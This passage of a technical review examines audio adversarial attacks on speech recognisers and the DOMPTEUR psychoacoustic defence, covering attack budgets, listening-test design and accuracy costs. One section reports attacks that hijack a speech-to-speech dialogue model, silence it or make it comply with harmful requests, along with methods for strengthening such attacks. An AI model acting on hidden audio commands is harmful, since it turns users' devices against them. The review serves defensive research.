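The simple transformations failed at the first cap the researchers tried. The two that rebuild the speech failed completely only at changes of 2,167 and about 2,500 (the paper's text gives 2,479, but its table gives 2,461). Both are more than 25 times as large as the change that fools DeepSpeech without a detector, a difference of nearly 30 dB. But the detector began to fail at smaller changes. With linear prediction and a cap of 1,000, it classified only 72.5% of recordings correctly.

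These results are more convincing than DOMPTEUR's in one respect, because the attack succeeded once Hussain and colleagues allowed a large enough perturbation, so the search was not simply stuck. The minimum it needed is less certain, since they tested no cap between 1,000 and 4,000. With mel inversion, only 31% of clips produced the exact target sentence after the transformation, but the detector still failed because the transcripts before and after were close enough to pass.

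The experiment shows less about audibility. Hussain and colleagues call both strong transformations perceptually informed, but linear prediction models how people produce speech, and neither method chooses which sounds to remove by whether people can hear them. The attacker also did not try to hide the perturbation under the carrier. A perturbation whose peak is a sixth of the carrier's would be easy to hear during pauses, but it might be much harder to hear if the attacker had kept it beneath loud vowels. Hussain and colleagues judged audibility by comparison with the background noise in a quiet room, about 31 dB below a person talking, which ignores masking.

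However, their simplest frequency filter, which turns down the low and high frequencies, made the attacker's perturbation only about 1 dB stronger, even though the attack now had to fool two transcripts at once. This agrees with Eisenhofer and colleagues' earlier finding that narrowing the band-pass filter raised an informed attacker's perturbation by only about 1 dB.

### Low-pass filters against uninformed and informed attackers

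Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2021), in *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, reported a much larger benefit from cutting high frequencies, but under easier conditions. Like the DOMPTEUR group, they worked at Ruhr University Bochum. They trained a small recogniser on recordings of the ten spoken digits, with two ways of saying zero. They processed the recordings with a low-pass filter that cuts frequencies above about 7,000 Hz, with slow feature analysis, or with both.

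Slow feature analysis looks for the combination of neighbouring samples that changes least over time. For an output signal *y*, it minimises the average squared rate of change:

$$\Delta(y) = \langle \dot{y}^2 \rangle_t$$

A constant signal would minimise this, so the method also requires *y* to have a fixed variance. Pizarro and colleagues built *y* from two consecutive samples, their squares and their product. With such a short window, the slowest combination is probably close to an average of the two samples, which acts as a gentle low-pass filter.

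The attack on each system used 1,000 recordings and random target strings of one to five digits. The WER measured against the attacker's digits was 10.46% for the unprotected recogniser, 44.32% with the low-pass filter, and 94.14% with both steps. On clean recordings, the low-pass filter left the WER unchanged at about 0.8%, while both steps together raised it to 2.21%.

Pizarro and colleagues also tested recognisers trained on processed speech but given unprocessed speech in use. These were as easy to attack as the unprotected one, with WERs between 9.99% and 12.66% against the attacker's digits. This is relevant to Eisenhofer and colleagues' observation that their networks transcribe ordinary speech well without the psychoacoustic filter. In Pizarro and colleagues' experiment, at least, training on processed speech gave no protection once the processing was removed.

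Pizarro and colleagues left attacks designed against the defense to future work. They did not measure how audible the attacks were, and a vocabulary of digits gives an attacker few sentences to choose from. The fourfold rise in the WER therefore shows how much existing attacks happen to rely on high frequencies, but little about how much harder the filter would make an attack by someone who knew of it.

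Tao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FIRM*, ran that missing test on a similar idea. They compared a recogniser's transcripts with and without a recursive low-pass filter, which computes each output sample partly from earlier outputs. The AUC was at least 0.99 against most existing attacks, but fell to between 0.62 and 0.76 when the attacker knew the filter. When they drew the filter's coefficients at random for every sample, the AUC stayed above 0.96. They attacked the randomised filter through an approximation to keep the computing manageable, and they acknowledge that a better model of the randomness might defeat the filter.

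### Budgets measured from the hearing threshold

To learn whether every successful attack is audible, researchers need to know how success changes as the attacker's limit moves from just below the hearing threshold to just above it. Neither a signal-to-noise ratio nor a cap on sample values can show this. The alternative is to set the attacker's budget relative to the threshold itself. For every frame *n* and frequency *k*, the level of the perturbation must satisfy:

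$$L_\delta(n,k) \leq \theta_x(n,k) + \Delta$$

Here $\theta_x$ is the threshold computed from the carrier, and Δ is the budget in decibels. At Δ = 0 the perturbation can reach but not exceed the threshold everywhere, and at Δ = −20 each component can have only a tenth of the threshold amplitude. A positive Δ corresponds to the tolerance that Schönherr and colleagues gave their attacker. In the earlier example, an 80 dB tone gave a threshold of 57.1 dB at 1,200 Hz, so a budget of 10 dB would allow the attacker a component of 67.1 dB there.

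Makarov and colleagues varied such a tolerance in their attack on speech enhancement. For each of 100 pairs of recordings, they tried to make the software turn the first, a noisy recording, into the sentence spoken in the second. They also capped the perturbation's total energy. Five versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, then transcribed the software's output.

For a network that maps noisy speech directly to clean speech, the average WER against the attacker's sentence was 20% at tolerances of both 40 dB and 20 dB. It rose to 49% at 10 dB and 137% at 0 dB. The attack therefore worked well when it could exceed the threshold by 20 dB and failed when it could not exceed it. An enhancement network that multiplies the noisy spectrogram by a mask gave almost identical results, with a WER of 23% at 20 dB and 134% at 0 dB.

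Neither network had any defense, so an undefended system can evidently also resist attacks below the threshold if the attacker's task is hard enough or the search is short. Makarov and colleagues ran 150 rounds, while Schönherr and colleagues had found that attacks with a strict threshold recovered when they ran for thousands of rounds. An attack that fails at 0 dB is therefore evidence for a defense only if the same attack succeeds on the undefended system.

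The tolerance also did not predict how damaged the input would sound. Makarov and colleagues computed POLQA scores, a software estimate of how listeners would rate speech quality. The attacked recording scored closest to the original at a tolerance of 20 dB (3.19) and furthest from it at 0 dB (2.55). The SNR followed the same pattern, at 12.9 and 7.9 dB. A search that cannot succeed may keep adding sound wherever the threshold allows until it reaches the energy cap. However, POLQA may misjudge masked noise.

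Diffusion models, which produce clean speech by removing noise over many partly random steps, were harder to attack. At the 20 dB tolerance, their WER against the attacker's sentence was 80%. Some of this resistance came from the randomness. With no limit on the perturbation, the WER was 47%, and it fell to 27% when the researchers fixed the random numbers in advance.

The other study to measure budgets this way is a preprint, *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026). It attacked a conversational system that listens and speaks at the same time. The system has 7 billion parameters and follows the design of Moshi, an existing system of this kind. An encoder turns incoming sound into lists of numbers, a quantiser replaces each list with the nearest entries in fixed codebooks, and the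 language model works with those entries. The attacker knew everything about the system and had 1,000 rounds and five fresh starts per attempt. The main goal was to hijack the conversation by making the system give a reply the attacker had chosen.

At a budget of 0 dB, the attack hijacked the undefended system in 91.7% of attempts, silenced it in 88.4%, and got it to comply with harmful requests in 76.2%. Against the defended system, these rates were 8.3%, 11.2% and 9.1%, respectively, and the hijack rate stayed below 9% at every budget from −20 to 0 dB. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the replies, except for silencing, which the researchers measured by how long the system stayed quiet.

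Whereas DOMPTEUR deletes masked sound before the network receives it, Shamsaie and Modarressi train the network to disregard it. They add random noise to the training speech, with the same strength profile across time and frequency as the masking threshold, and then add more noise to the encoder's output. An extra loss term penalises differences between the system's predictions for the noisy and clean versions. The method changes only the training, and it raised the WER on ordinary speech just slightly, from 7.4% to 7.7%.

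Most of the protection came from the other steps, though the masking-shaped noise also helped. Training without this noise still cut the hijack rate to 14.9%. Adding ordinary noise of the same power during training cut it only to 41.5%. Training on adversarial examples, the usual method, cut it to 19.4% and took more than twice as long as the new method.

If the computed threshold matches what people hear, the 8.3% hijack rate at 0 dB means that about one attempt in twelve was a successful inaudible attack, so the strict claim that every inaudible perturbation fails does not hold. Shamsaie and Modarressi reported no listening test, so it is unknown whether 0 dB is the true boundary of audibility. They also tested no positive budgets. Success might jump just above the threshold, as expected if attacks must be audible to work, or stay low for another 20 dB, which would mean that the training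 had made the system more robust in general.

They also give a mathematical guarantee for a slower version that runs the model on 1,000 noisy copies of its input and takes the most common answer. By their approximate conversion, the guarantee covers budgets only up to about −26 dB, far below any attack they tried. They present it as a lower bound on robustness and rely on experiments for larger budgets.

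The attack may have been too weak, because the attacker computed each adjustment as if the quantiser changed nothing. Carlini and Wagner had used the same shortcut for MP3. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) tested this shortcut on neural codecs, which are networks that compress sound with the same kind of quantiser. Using untargeted attacks, they tested three codecs, including Mimi, on which Shamsaie and Modarressi modelled theirs, in front of two recognisers.

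The codec seemed to help a great deal when the attacker ignored it. At one noise level, Whisper's WER was 38.46% without a codec and 8.94% with Mimi, and moderate compression worked best. The codecs looked robust even to an informed attacker who used the shortcut gradient. Prescott and colleagues then computed the attack with a smooth blend of several codebook entries in place of the quantiser's nearest one, and tested it on the real quantiser. The advantage of moderate compression largely disappeared.

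The same shortcut worked in 91.7% of attempts on Shamsaie and Modarressi's undefended system, which also contains a quantiser, so the quantiser alone does not make it useless. But their training may have changed the network so that the shortcut guides attacks less well. A smoother attack of the kind Prescott and colleagues used would show whether the 8.3% figure holds. Shamsaie and Modarressi released their preprint in September 2026, and no independent group appears to have replicated its results.

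## Listening tests

The defence is meant to make adversarial perturbations audible, but signal-to-noise ratios measure only how much sound an attacker adds. Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore asked 355 people to rate some of their adversarial examples. Neither Shah and Raj nor Shamsaie and Modarressi ran listening tests, so most of the direct evidence that a filter modelled on hearing makes attacks audible comes from Eisenhofer and colleagues' study.

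### The study of DOMPTEUR

Eisenhofer and colleagues used a MUSHRA test (Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor), a method that audio engineers use to compare codecs. The listener hears the original recording, labelled as such, and several unlabelled versions of it, and rates each version from 0 (bad) to 100 (excellent). The unlabelled versions include an exact copy of the original, called the hidden reference, and a deliberately degraded copy, called the anchor. A careful listener should rate the hidden reference highest and the anchor lowest.

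The study had six sets of recordings, two each with speech, music and birdsong as the carrier. Each set contained six versions of one carrier: the hidden reference, the anchor, a hidden attack on unfiltered Kaldi, and adaptive attacks on DOMPTEUR at Φ = 0, 6 and 12.

Eisenhofer and colleagues built the anchor from the attacks because listeners could easily have picked out one that sounded damaged in a different way. They scaled three of the set's perturbations (presumably the three against DOMPTEUR) to equal energy and added them to the original. They made the result at least 6 dB noisier, by SNRseg, than any attack in the set.

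The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each $3 for about 20 minutes. Participants had to use a computer, not a phone, but could use either headphones or loudspeakers. The researchers excluded anyone who could not tell the anchor from the reference. The remaining participants each rated all 36 recordings.

The paper presents the ratings only in a chart, which covers the participants who used loudspeakers. Eisenhofer and colleagues put the recordings from the study online.

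### What the F test compares

The main result comes from an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between the average ratings of the six versions with the disagreement among listeners about each version. The test statistic, F(5, 12780), was 8,335.6, far more than chance could produce. A second figure, η², is the share of all the variance in the ratings that the version accounts for:

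$$\eta^2 = \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}} = 0.765$$

Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude from this that DOMPTEUR forces perturbations into the range people can hear.

The test can't support that conclusion, because the six versions included the original and the anchor. Suppose filtering had changed nothing, and listeners had given all four attacks an average of 50, the original 90 and the anchor 10, with a standard deviation of 12 points around each average. The variance between versions would be 533 and the variance within them 144, so η² would be 0.79. A filter with no effect could have produced a slightly stronger result than the published one.

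The useful comparison is between attacks on the same carrier. A researcher could subtract each listener's rating of the attack at Φ = 0 from their rating of the hidden attack on Kaldi, then test whether the average difference is above zero. Eisenhofer and colleagues report no such test. They write that listeners could easily tell attacks on DOMPTEUR from attacks on the unfiltered system. The chart may support this, but they report no statistics that test it.

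For each kind of carrier, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts the rating mainly from the version. It explained 82% of the variance for speech, 76% for music and 69% for birdsong. The coefficients (−0.905, −0.871 and −0.830) are almost exactly the negative square roots of these shares, which suggests that they numbered the versions from 1 (original) to 6 (anchor) and fitted a straight line.

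If so, the regressions are better evidence than the F test that the filter has an effect. If listeners had rated all four attacks alike, a straight line could have explained at most 71% of the variance, even if the listeners agreed perfectly. The speech and music results exceed that limit, so listeners must have rated some attacks worse than others. Birdsong falls just short at 69%, but real listeners disagree, so even that would be hard to reach if all the attacks had sounded equally bad.

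The regressions do not show which attacks differed. Listeners may have rated the hidden attack on Kaldi well and all three attacks on DOMPTEUR equally badly, in which case deleting inaudible sound would be enough to expose an attacker. But the ratings may instead have dropped only at Φ = 6 and 12, in which case exposing an attacker would require the margin, which reduces accuracy.

The F test also treats the 12,780 ratings as independent, as if each came from a different person. In fact, 355 listeners each gave 36 ratings, and someone who is sensitive to noise will mark down many of the recordings. Correcting for this would be unlikely to overturn a result this large, and Eisenhofer and colleagues did adjust the standard errors in their regressions for clusters of related ratings. They also had more than enough listeners. They calculated that they needed 324 people to detect an effect with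 an η² of 0.50, but a few dozen ratings would be enough.

Headphone users gave slightly higher ratings than loudspeaker users, and Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest they may have heard the sound better. Adding the device to the model raised the explained variance by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. The researchers call the effect significant for all three kinds of carrier, but their table marks it as significant only for speech and birdsong. An average over all versions also can't show whether headphone users heard faint noise in the hidden attack that loudspeaker users missed, which would matter more for the defense.

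### Six carriers, chosen from the successes

Eisenhofer and colleagues could use only carriers on which all four attacks had worked, and from these they chose the ones with the least noise at Φ = 12. Only two of the 50 speech attacks had succeeded at that margin, so the two speech sets are probably those two recordings, although the researchers do not confirm this. For music and birdsong, they could choose from at most three and five recordings, respectively.

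If this inference is right, the perturbations at Φ = 12 had about 23 and 59 times the energy of the speech, and listeners almost certainly heard them. The noise in the noisier set's anchor must have had more than 200 times the energy of the speech. People tend to spread their ratings over the range of quality they hear, so a very bad anchor may have raised the ratings of the milder attacks.

Choosing the cleanest examples was fair to the attacker at Φ = 12, but not necessarily at the smaller margins. At Φ = 0 the attack had succeeded on every recording, so the least noisy examples, which a real attacker would use, may have come from carriers that were not in the study. The noise that listeners judged also came from an adaptive attack that was not designed to keep it below the hearing threshold.

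More participants would not have solved these problems. If one speech clip has a long pause that exposes the noise, all 355 listeners will hear it, and the results will be precise only for that clip. More clips would have helped, and other studies have used far more. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes a listening study with 3,000 music clips, each altered in six ways. Volunteers heard the original and two altered versions, then picked the version closer to the original. They compared all 15 possible pairs for every clip, for a total of 45,000 comparisons.

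### Hearing, noticing and suspecting

Researchers can ask listeners three different things about an attack:

- Can they hear a difference when the original is there for comparison?
- Would they notice anything odd without the original?
- Would they suspect that someone is attacking them?

A MUSHRA test measures only how a recording compares with the original, a comparison a victim normally can't make. A person who notices an odd noise may blame a bad connection or a cheap loudspeaker.

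MUSHRA isn't ideal even for hearing differences, because it mainly serves to assess intermediate sound quality, as Vadillo and Santana (2020) point out in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*. A good adversarial perturbation should be a small impairment, and audio engineers have dedicated tests for those. Vadillo and Santana also note that in Schönherr and colleagues' 2019 MUSHRA test, adversarial examples scored considerably lower than clean recordings. People could therefore already hear the hidden attacks on Kaldi beside the originals before anyone had added a filter, so by this measure DOMPTEUR may have made attacks sound worse but did not make inaudible attacks audible.

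An ABX test is more sensitive to small differences. The listener hears recordings A and B, then X, chosen at random from the two, and says which one X was. Listeners who can't hear a difference are right half the time. They get 12 or more out of 16 correct only about 4% of the time, so a listener who reaches that score probably hears a difference. Vadillo and Santana mention two earlier studies that used ABX tests on audio attacks.

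An ABX test would suit the defender's claim, but the researchers would have to test the least noisy adversarial examples that still work at each margin. They would also need enough participants and repetitions to tell whether listeners couldn't hear the change or just guessed wrong by chance.

### Judging a recording without the original

Qin and colleagues ran listening tests on the same attack with and without the original recording for comparison. They recruited 80 people online and assigned each to one of three experiments of 20 tasks each. Participants wore headphones and could replay the recordings. The table compares Qin and colleagues' hidden attack with Carlini and Wagner's older attack, which does not account for masking.

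| Task | Hidden attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear one recording: does it contain any background noise? | 23% said yes | 66% said yes | 19% said yes |
| Hear the original and the attack: which sounds more natural? | 66% chose the original | 82% chose the original | 50% expected by chance |
| Hear two recordings: are they identical? | 76% said yes | 24% said yes | 85% said yes |

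Qin and colleagues consider the test with a single recording the most representative of a real attack. The difference between 23% and 19% in that test was not statistically significant. When people could compare the same recordings with the originals, they picked the original 66% of the time, so many of them could hear the change.

A difference that isn't significant may still exist. The 80 participants were spread over three experiments, so about 27 answered the question about single recordings. If each of the three kinds of recording made up a third of their tasks, the true difference between hidden attacks and clean recordings could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 12 percentage points. This estimate is rough because Qin and colleagues don't break down the number of answers.

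Listeners also learn during a test. In the second half, participants were about 3% better at telling adversarial examples from clean audio. When Qin and colleagues repeated the experiments with attacks built to survive room echoes, listeners heard noise in 83% of the hidden examples and in all of those without hiding. Listeners reported noise in only 6% of the clean recordings, down from 19%. Qin and colleagues think that people had learned what to listen for from the obviously noisy examples.

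MUSHRA results are a poor guide to what an unsuspecting person would notice. Participants in the DOMPTEUR study heard the original, four attacks and a very noisy anchor side by side, which trained them to hear the differences. Someone who hears a single attack in a video has no such training. An attack that sounds bad in a MUSHRA test may therefore go unnoticed, although this is unlikely if the noise is much stronger than the carrier.

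In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) revealed the attack to listeners in steps. They ran a separate survey for each of six adversarial examples, with 25 participants per survey. Participants heard the example three times. After the first, they said whether they had heard anything abnormal. The researchers then told them that the recording contained a voice and asked which words they heard. Finally, the researchers asked participants to choose the hidden phrase from a list of eight.

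For five of the six examples, only one or two of the 25 people chose the right phrase, fewer than the roughly three expected from guessing. Yakura and Sakuma conclude that their examples "sound like mere noise" and are almost unnoticeable. But a listener who fails to find a hidden phrase may still have noticed the noise. According to Qin and colleagues, these attacks often used stronger perturbations than their own, and in one case the perturbation was stronger than the carrier.

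Vadillo and Santana describe two studies of commands hidden in songs, both with listeners on Mechanical Turk, that had similarly mixed results. Almost nobody heard speech in the altered songs, but a considerable share noticed an abnormal noise.

The wording of the question can also make listeners more likely to notice an attack. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes a survey in which 25 of the researchers' colleagues and friends heard a single recording and decided whether it was clean, meaning free of unusual noise, artifacts or manipulations. Reading the word "manipulations" prompts people to listen for them, which a victim has no reason to do. The audio player also displayed a small waveform, which may have revealed noise in passages that should have been silent.

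None of these studies measured suspicion directly. Asking listeners about noise or abnormality alerts them that there may be something to find, and people who notice static may not conclude that someone is attacking their voice assistant.

### Measurements that stand in for listeners

Many researchers skip listening tests and rely on a formula. Carlini and Wagner, like Hussain and colleagues after them, compared the perturbation's peak with the carrier's:

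$$\text{dB}_x(\delta) = \max_i 20 \log_{10} |\delta_i| - \max_i 20 \log_{10} |x_i|$$

Vadillo and Santana played 18 listeners attacks on a system that recognises one-word commands, and found the conventional measures unreliable. A later version of the study had 36 listeners, according to *Seeking a Way of Preventing Audio Models for AI Machine Learning*, a summary on SoS-VO, a website for security researchers.

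On the demonstration page for *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, Vadillo and Santana describe perturbations at around −32 dB as easy to detect, although many researchers had assumed that anything below that level was acceptable. Their alternative measure ranks some of the examples in a different order. The usual formula gives −30 dB for one example and −35 dB for another, which makes the second quieter, but their measure gives −13 dB and −8 dB, which makes the second louder. The usual formula probably fails because it uses only peaks, so it gives the same result whether the noise lies under a vowel or in the silence around it.

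Vadillo and Santana played listeners universal perturbations, single noises that work on many recordings. Perturbations computed for one recording at a time were clearly imperceptible in early trials, so the researchers chose universal ones, which need more noise. Their recogniser only sorted single words into 12 classes, so their results discredit the formula but don't show how audible a sentence-length attack on a filtered system would be.

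Listening tests also use proxies for how people would perceive an attack. Abdullah and colleagues define an attack as imperceptible if people are "unable to semantically distinguish" it from the original, so a recording full of static would qualify if people understood the same words. In their comparison with Carlini and Wagner's attack, listeners who found the older attack noisier also rated how annoying the difference was. Between 67% and 98% of them, depending on the recording, called it at least slightly annoying. Annoyance may be closer to an everyday reaction than a quality score is, but these ratings describe only the difference between two attacks.

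### Tests still missing for the filter

Researchers could test whether people would notice attacks on DOMPTEUR by playing each participant one recording, without the original for comparison or any mention of attacks. One group would hear the clean version, and the other groups would hear attacks at different margins. An everyday task, such as rating a song, would keep people from listening for noise. Afterwards, researchers would ask participants an open question about what they had noticed.

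Such a study could be small if the attacks are as noisy as their SNRseg suggests. If 19% of people report noise in a clean recording and 50% in an attacked one, about 35 listeners per version would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a rise from 19% to 23%, as in Qin and colleagues' experiment, would take about 1,600 listeners per version. The DOMPTEUR study had 355 participants, enough to test noisy attacks this way but not well-hidden ones.

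Listeners could also check the filter's estimate of the hearing threshold without any attack, by comparing speech run through the published filter with the unfiltered recording in an ABX test at increasing margins Φ. If they heard a difference at Φ = 0, the estimated threshold would be too high. If they heard none until Φ = 6, it would be about 6 dB too low for those listeners and recordings. Eisenhofer and colleagues report no such test, so it is unclear how much of the recommended 12 dB margin only makes up for errors in the hearing model.

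## What filtering costs in recognition accuracy

A larger filter margin makes attacks louder, but it also removes sound that the recogniser could use to tell words apart. Eisenhofer and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy by training recognisers at many settings and testing them on ordinary, unattacked speech.

### Error rates on ordinary speech

The test set consists of 333 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, read aloud, about 42 minutes in total. For each setting, Eisenhofer and colleagues published the lowest WER of the three networks they trained. The published percentages are all consistent with a test set of 5,643 words. At that length, the 5.90% WER of an unmodified Kaldi corresponds to 333 errors, an average of one per sentence.

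The band-pass filter on its own slightly improved this. With cut-offs at 200 and 7,000 Hz the WER fell to 5.55%, which is 20 fewer errors. Narrower bands gave these WERs:

| Lower cut-off | Up to 7,000 Hz | Up to 5,000 Hz | Up to 3,000 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 Hz | 5.90% | 5.94% | 6.40% |
| 500 Hz | 6.50% | 6.33% | 7.09% |

The narrowest band discards more than two thirds of the frequency range and costs 1.19 points compared with unfiltered Kaldi.

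The psychoacoustic filter reduces recognition accuracy at every margin for which Eisenhofer and colleagues state a number. Without the band-pass filter, the word error rate (WER) was 6.50% at Φ = 0 and 8.05% at Φ = 14. With the band-pass filter, it was 6.10% and 7.83%. For other margins, they show the WER only in a chart, where it rises with Φ.

They recommend a margin Φ of at least 12 and report that it raises the word error rate (WER) by at least 1.82 percentage points, but they don't name the baseline. The WER at Φ = 12 was probably about 7.37%, which assumes a baseline of 5.55% and matches 416 errors in the 5,643-word test set. A baseline of 5.90% would give 7.72%, which no whole number of errors produces.

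### Accuracy and protection at the same margin

The next table combines these error rates with the results of the attack experiments on speech. Every row with a margin includes the band-pass filter, and the row for Kaldi uses the attack without hiding.

| Setting | WER on ordinary speech (%) | Errors per 100 sentences | Successful attacks out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered Kaldi | 5.90 | 100 | 50 |
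| Φ = 0 | 6.10 | 103 | 50 |
| Φ = 12 | about 7.37 (inferred) | 125 | 2 |
| Φ = 14 | 7.83 | 133 | 0 |

At Φ = 0 the recogniser was almost as accurate as Kaldi, but the attack worked on every recording. Raising Φ to 12 made the attack fail nearly every time, but the recogniser then made a quarter more errors than Kaldi. Eisenhofer and colleagues write that they achieve their headline figure of 24.33 dB "while remaining accurate for benign inputs", but that figure comes from the less accurate setting, Φ = 12.

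A developer might want an intermediate setting. At Φ = 6 the WER presumably lies between 6.10% and 7.37%, but 46 of the 50 attacks still succeeded. The WER also seems to rise faster at the top of the range, by about 0.23 points per decibel between Φ = 12 and Φ = 14, compared with about 0.11 between Φ = 0 and Φ = 12.

A quarter more errors may be tolerable in a device that recognises only a few dozen commands, but a nuisance in dictation. The test covers only clean recordings of people reading newspaper sentences. The filter probably adds more errors in noisy settings such as a kitchen than the table shows, as Shah and Raj's masking filter did.

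### How far to trust small differences

If word errors were independent, a WER of 5.90% on 5,643 words would have a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. But errors cluster in hard sentences and unfamiliar voices, and the recording codes suggest that there were only eight speakers. The results could shift by more than 0.6 points with eight different speakers.

Comparing two recognisers on the same sentences is more precise, because both encounter the same hard words. Suppose the band-pass recogniser corrected 60 of Kaldi's errors and made 40 new ones. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 10 (the square root of the 100 changes), so a gap of 20 would be borderline evidence of an improvement. With 110 errors corrected and 90 new ones, the same gap would be weak evidence. Eisenhofer and colleagues give only the totals.

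Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting values make different mistakes. Each published figure is the best of three networks, so it looks better than a typical run. Comparisons between margins are still roughly fair, because each margin had three attempts. The band-pass filter had more chances to do well, because 200–7,000 Hz was the best of many combinations with three networks each, while unfiltered Kaldi had only three networks. Eisenhofer and colleagues mention no separate recordings for choosing the band, so the 5.55% is probably a little optimistic.

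The reported WERs contain some noise. With a lower cut-off of 500 Hz, removing everything between 5,000 and 7,000 Hz lowered the WER from 6.50% to 6.33%, although narrower bands generally did worse. The 0.2-point difference between unfiltered Kaldi and DOMPTEUR at Φ = 0 therefore means little. The gain from the band-pass filter is somewhat more credible because it appeared in three comparisons: 0.35 points without the psychoacoustic filter, 0.40 at Φ = 0 and 0.22 at Φ = 14. Chance is unlikely to explain the 83 extra errors at Φ = 12 or the 109 at Φ = 14.

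Outside evidence also gives some support for the accuracy loss at Φ = 0. In Shah and Raj's experiments, adding a masking step to gammatone features made a modern recogniser 0.37 points worse on audiobooks.

### Swapping filtered and unfiltered speech

To find out whether recognisers use inaudible sound, Eisenhofer and colleagues gave three of them the same speech with and without psychoacoustic filtering at Φ = 0. (They write that the recordings came from the training set, but the error rates match those for the test set, so this looks like a slip.)

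| Recogniser | WER on unfiltered speech (%) | WER on filtered speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Kaldi | 5.90 | 8.74 |
| Trained with the psychoacoustic filter | 6.20 | 6.50 |
| Trained with both filters | 6.33 | 6.10 |

Kaldi made 160 more errors when the inaudible parts of the audio were removed. The results for the two retrained networks changed by 0.30 and 0.23 points, which is close to the random variation in the test. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that Kaldi, unlike their own networks, relies heavily on inaudible sound.

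In the middle row, a network trained on filtered speech made 367 errors on such speech, against Kaldi's 493. Retraining removed 126 of the 160 extra errors. The other 34 are a rough estimate of how much useful information the inaudible sound carried, though they may be partly due to chance. After retraining, a network could get nearly all the information that Kaldi had taken from the inaudible parts from the audible parts instead.

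Either the missing cues or the unfamiliar empty cells could have caused the 126 errors. To find out which, researchers could fill the deleted cells with random noise at the level of the original sound, which would make the spectrogram look natural again without restoring the cues. If Kaldi's WER then went back to about 6%, the empty cells caused the errors.

### Attacks that delete weak components

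Some attacks work by deleting faint sound. In a spectrum-reduction attack, the attacker splits a recording into words or single speech sounds, computes the frequency components of each piece, removes the weakest ones and converts the rest back to audio. People can still understand the sentence, but recognisers often transcribe it wrongly. Somebody could use this to get banned speech past a video platform's automatic moderation.

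Wang, Sun and Li (2023), in *Compensating Removed Frequency Components*, tried the attack on two older recognisers, DeepSpeech and CMU Sphinx. Removing 85% of the components raised the average WER from 49% to 90%. The filter had a far smaller effect on Kaldi, but the attack is much cruder because it removes components by strength, whether or not people can hear them, and aims only to keep the sentence understandable. Both recognisers also performed badly without the attack.

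Wang and colleagues' defense comes close to the missing control experiment. Their software estimates each deleted component as a weighted sum of its remaining neighbours, then adds faint white noise to the whole recording. Neither step can restore what the attacker removed from the recording, because the sum uses only what is left and the noise is random. Even so, the WER fell from 90% to 57%, which undoes about four fifths of the damage. The gaps themselves apparently caused most of the harm, rather than the missing cues. The same may be true of Kaldi on filtered speech, though DeepSpeech and Sphinx are different systems and the attack's deletions were much larger.

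Wang and colleagues found that the recognisers made consonant errors in 73.7% of the attacked recordings inspected and vowel errors in 68.4%. After the repair, consonant errors remained in 63.6%, but vowel errors in only 22.7%. Consonants are weaker and shorter than vowels, so a recogniser has less to reconstruct them from. A filter margin well above the hearing threshold probably also damages consonants first, which would explain why accuracy falls faster at high margins.

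### Does speech lie between 300 and 5,000 Hz?

Eisenhofer and colleagues justify the band-pass filter by writing that the human voice is limited to about 300–5,000 Hz. They cite *The perceptual significance of high-frequency energy in the human voice*, a 2014 review in which Monson, Hunter and colleagues argue nearly the opposite. The reviewers start from the observation that voices produce energy up to 20,000 Hz and beyond. They write that researchers had neglected energy above about 5,000 Hz, but "it was never shown to be perceptually insignificant".

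The neglect of high frequencies in speech goes back to the telephone. Engineers at Bell Laboratories wanted to know how little of the voice they could transmit. In their tests, listeners still understood about 95% of speech when everything above 4,000 Hz was missing, and the engineers' model predicted no further gain beyond 7,000 Hz. These results partly explain why telephone networks carry such a narrow band. High frequencies were also neglected because early instruments couldn't measure their faint energy, which is stronger than people once thought. In one newer study that Monson and colleagues review, the energy above 5,700 Hz was only 15 dB below the overall level of normal speech.

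High frequencies matter most for consonants. In one study of 20 speakers, the hiss of "s" and "z" peaked at around 7,000 Hz and that of "f" at around 8,000 Hz. Three listeners in another study still identified 92% of consonants in syllables with everything between 800 and 3,150 Hz removed. They identified 44% when they heard only the sound below 800 Hz, and 75% when they also heard the sound above 8,000 Hz. Children depend on high frequencies more than adults do. In a study of made-up words, children who heard nothing above 4,000 Hz needed three times as many repetitions to learn them as children who heard up to 9,000 Hz.

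The stated range is therefore wrong for the voice, but the filter Eisenhofer and colleagues used fits the evidence better. Its upper cut-off is 7,000 Hz, above which the Bell Laboratories model predicted no further gains, and it removes only the top 1,000 Hz of the recogniser's input.

Kaldi lost only 0.04 points with the 300–5,000 Hz band, which seems to contradict the review. But the decoder can often use the rest of a newspaper sentence to choose between "sin" and "fin". It can't do that with a surname or a one-word command, so names would be a harder test of the band-pass filter.

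### Band-limited audio and current recognisers

Recognisers have changed a great deal since DOMPTEUR, and several recent studies have tested newer ones on speech without high frequencies. None used a masking filter, so their results apply only to the band-pass half of the defense.

Basu, K J and colleagues (2026), in *Factors affecting ASR performance*, tested two Hindi recognisers, one of them a version of Whisper. Removing everything above 3,400 Hz left the WER close to that of the original recordings, while sending the speech through GSM, the codec of second-generation mobile phones, consistently raised it. Basu and colleagues conclude that limited bandwidth is the most damaging factor, but their results point to the codec, since both versions of the audio had lost the high frequencies and only the one with GSM's rounding had a clearly higher WER.

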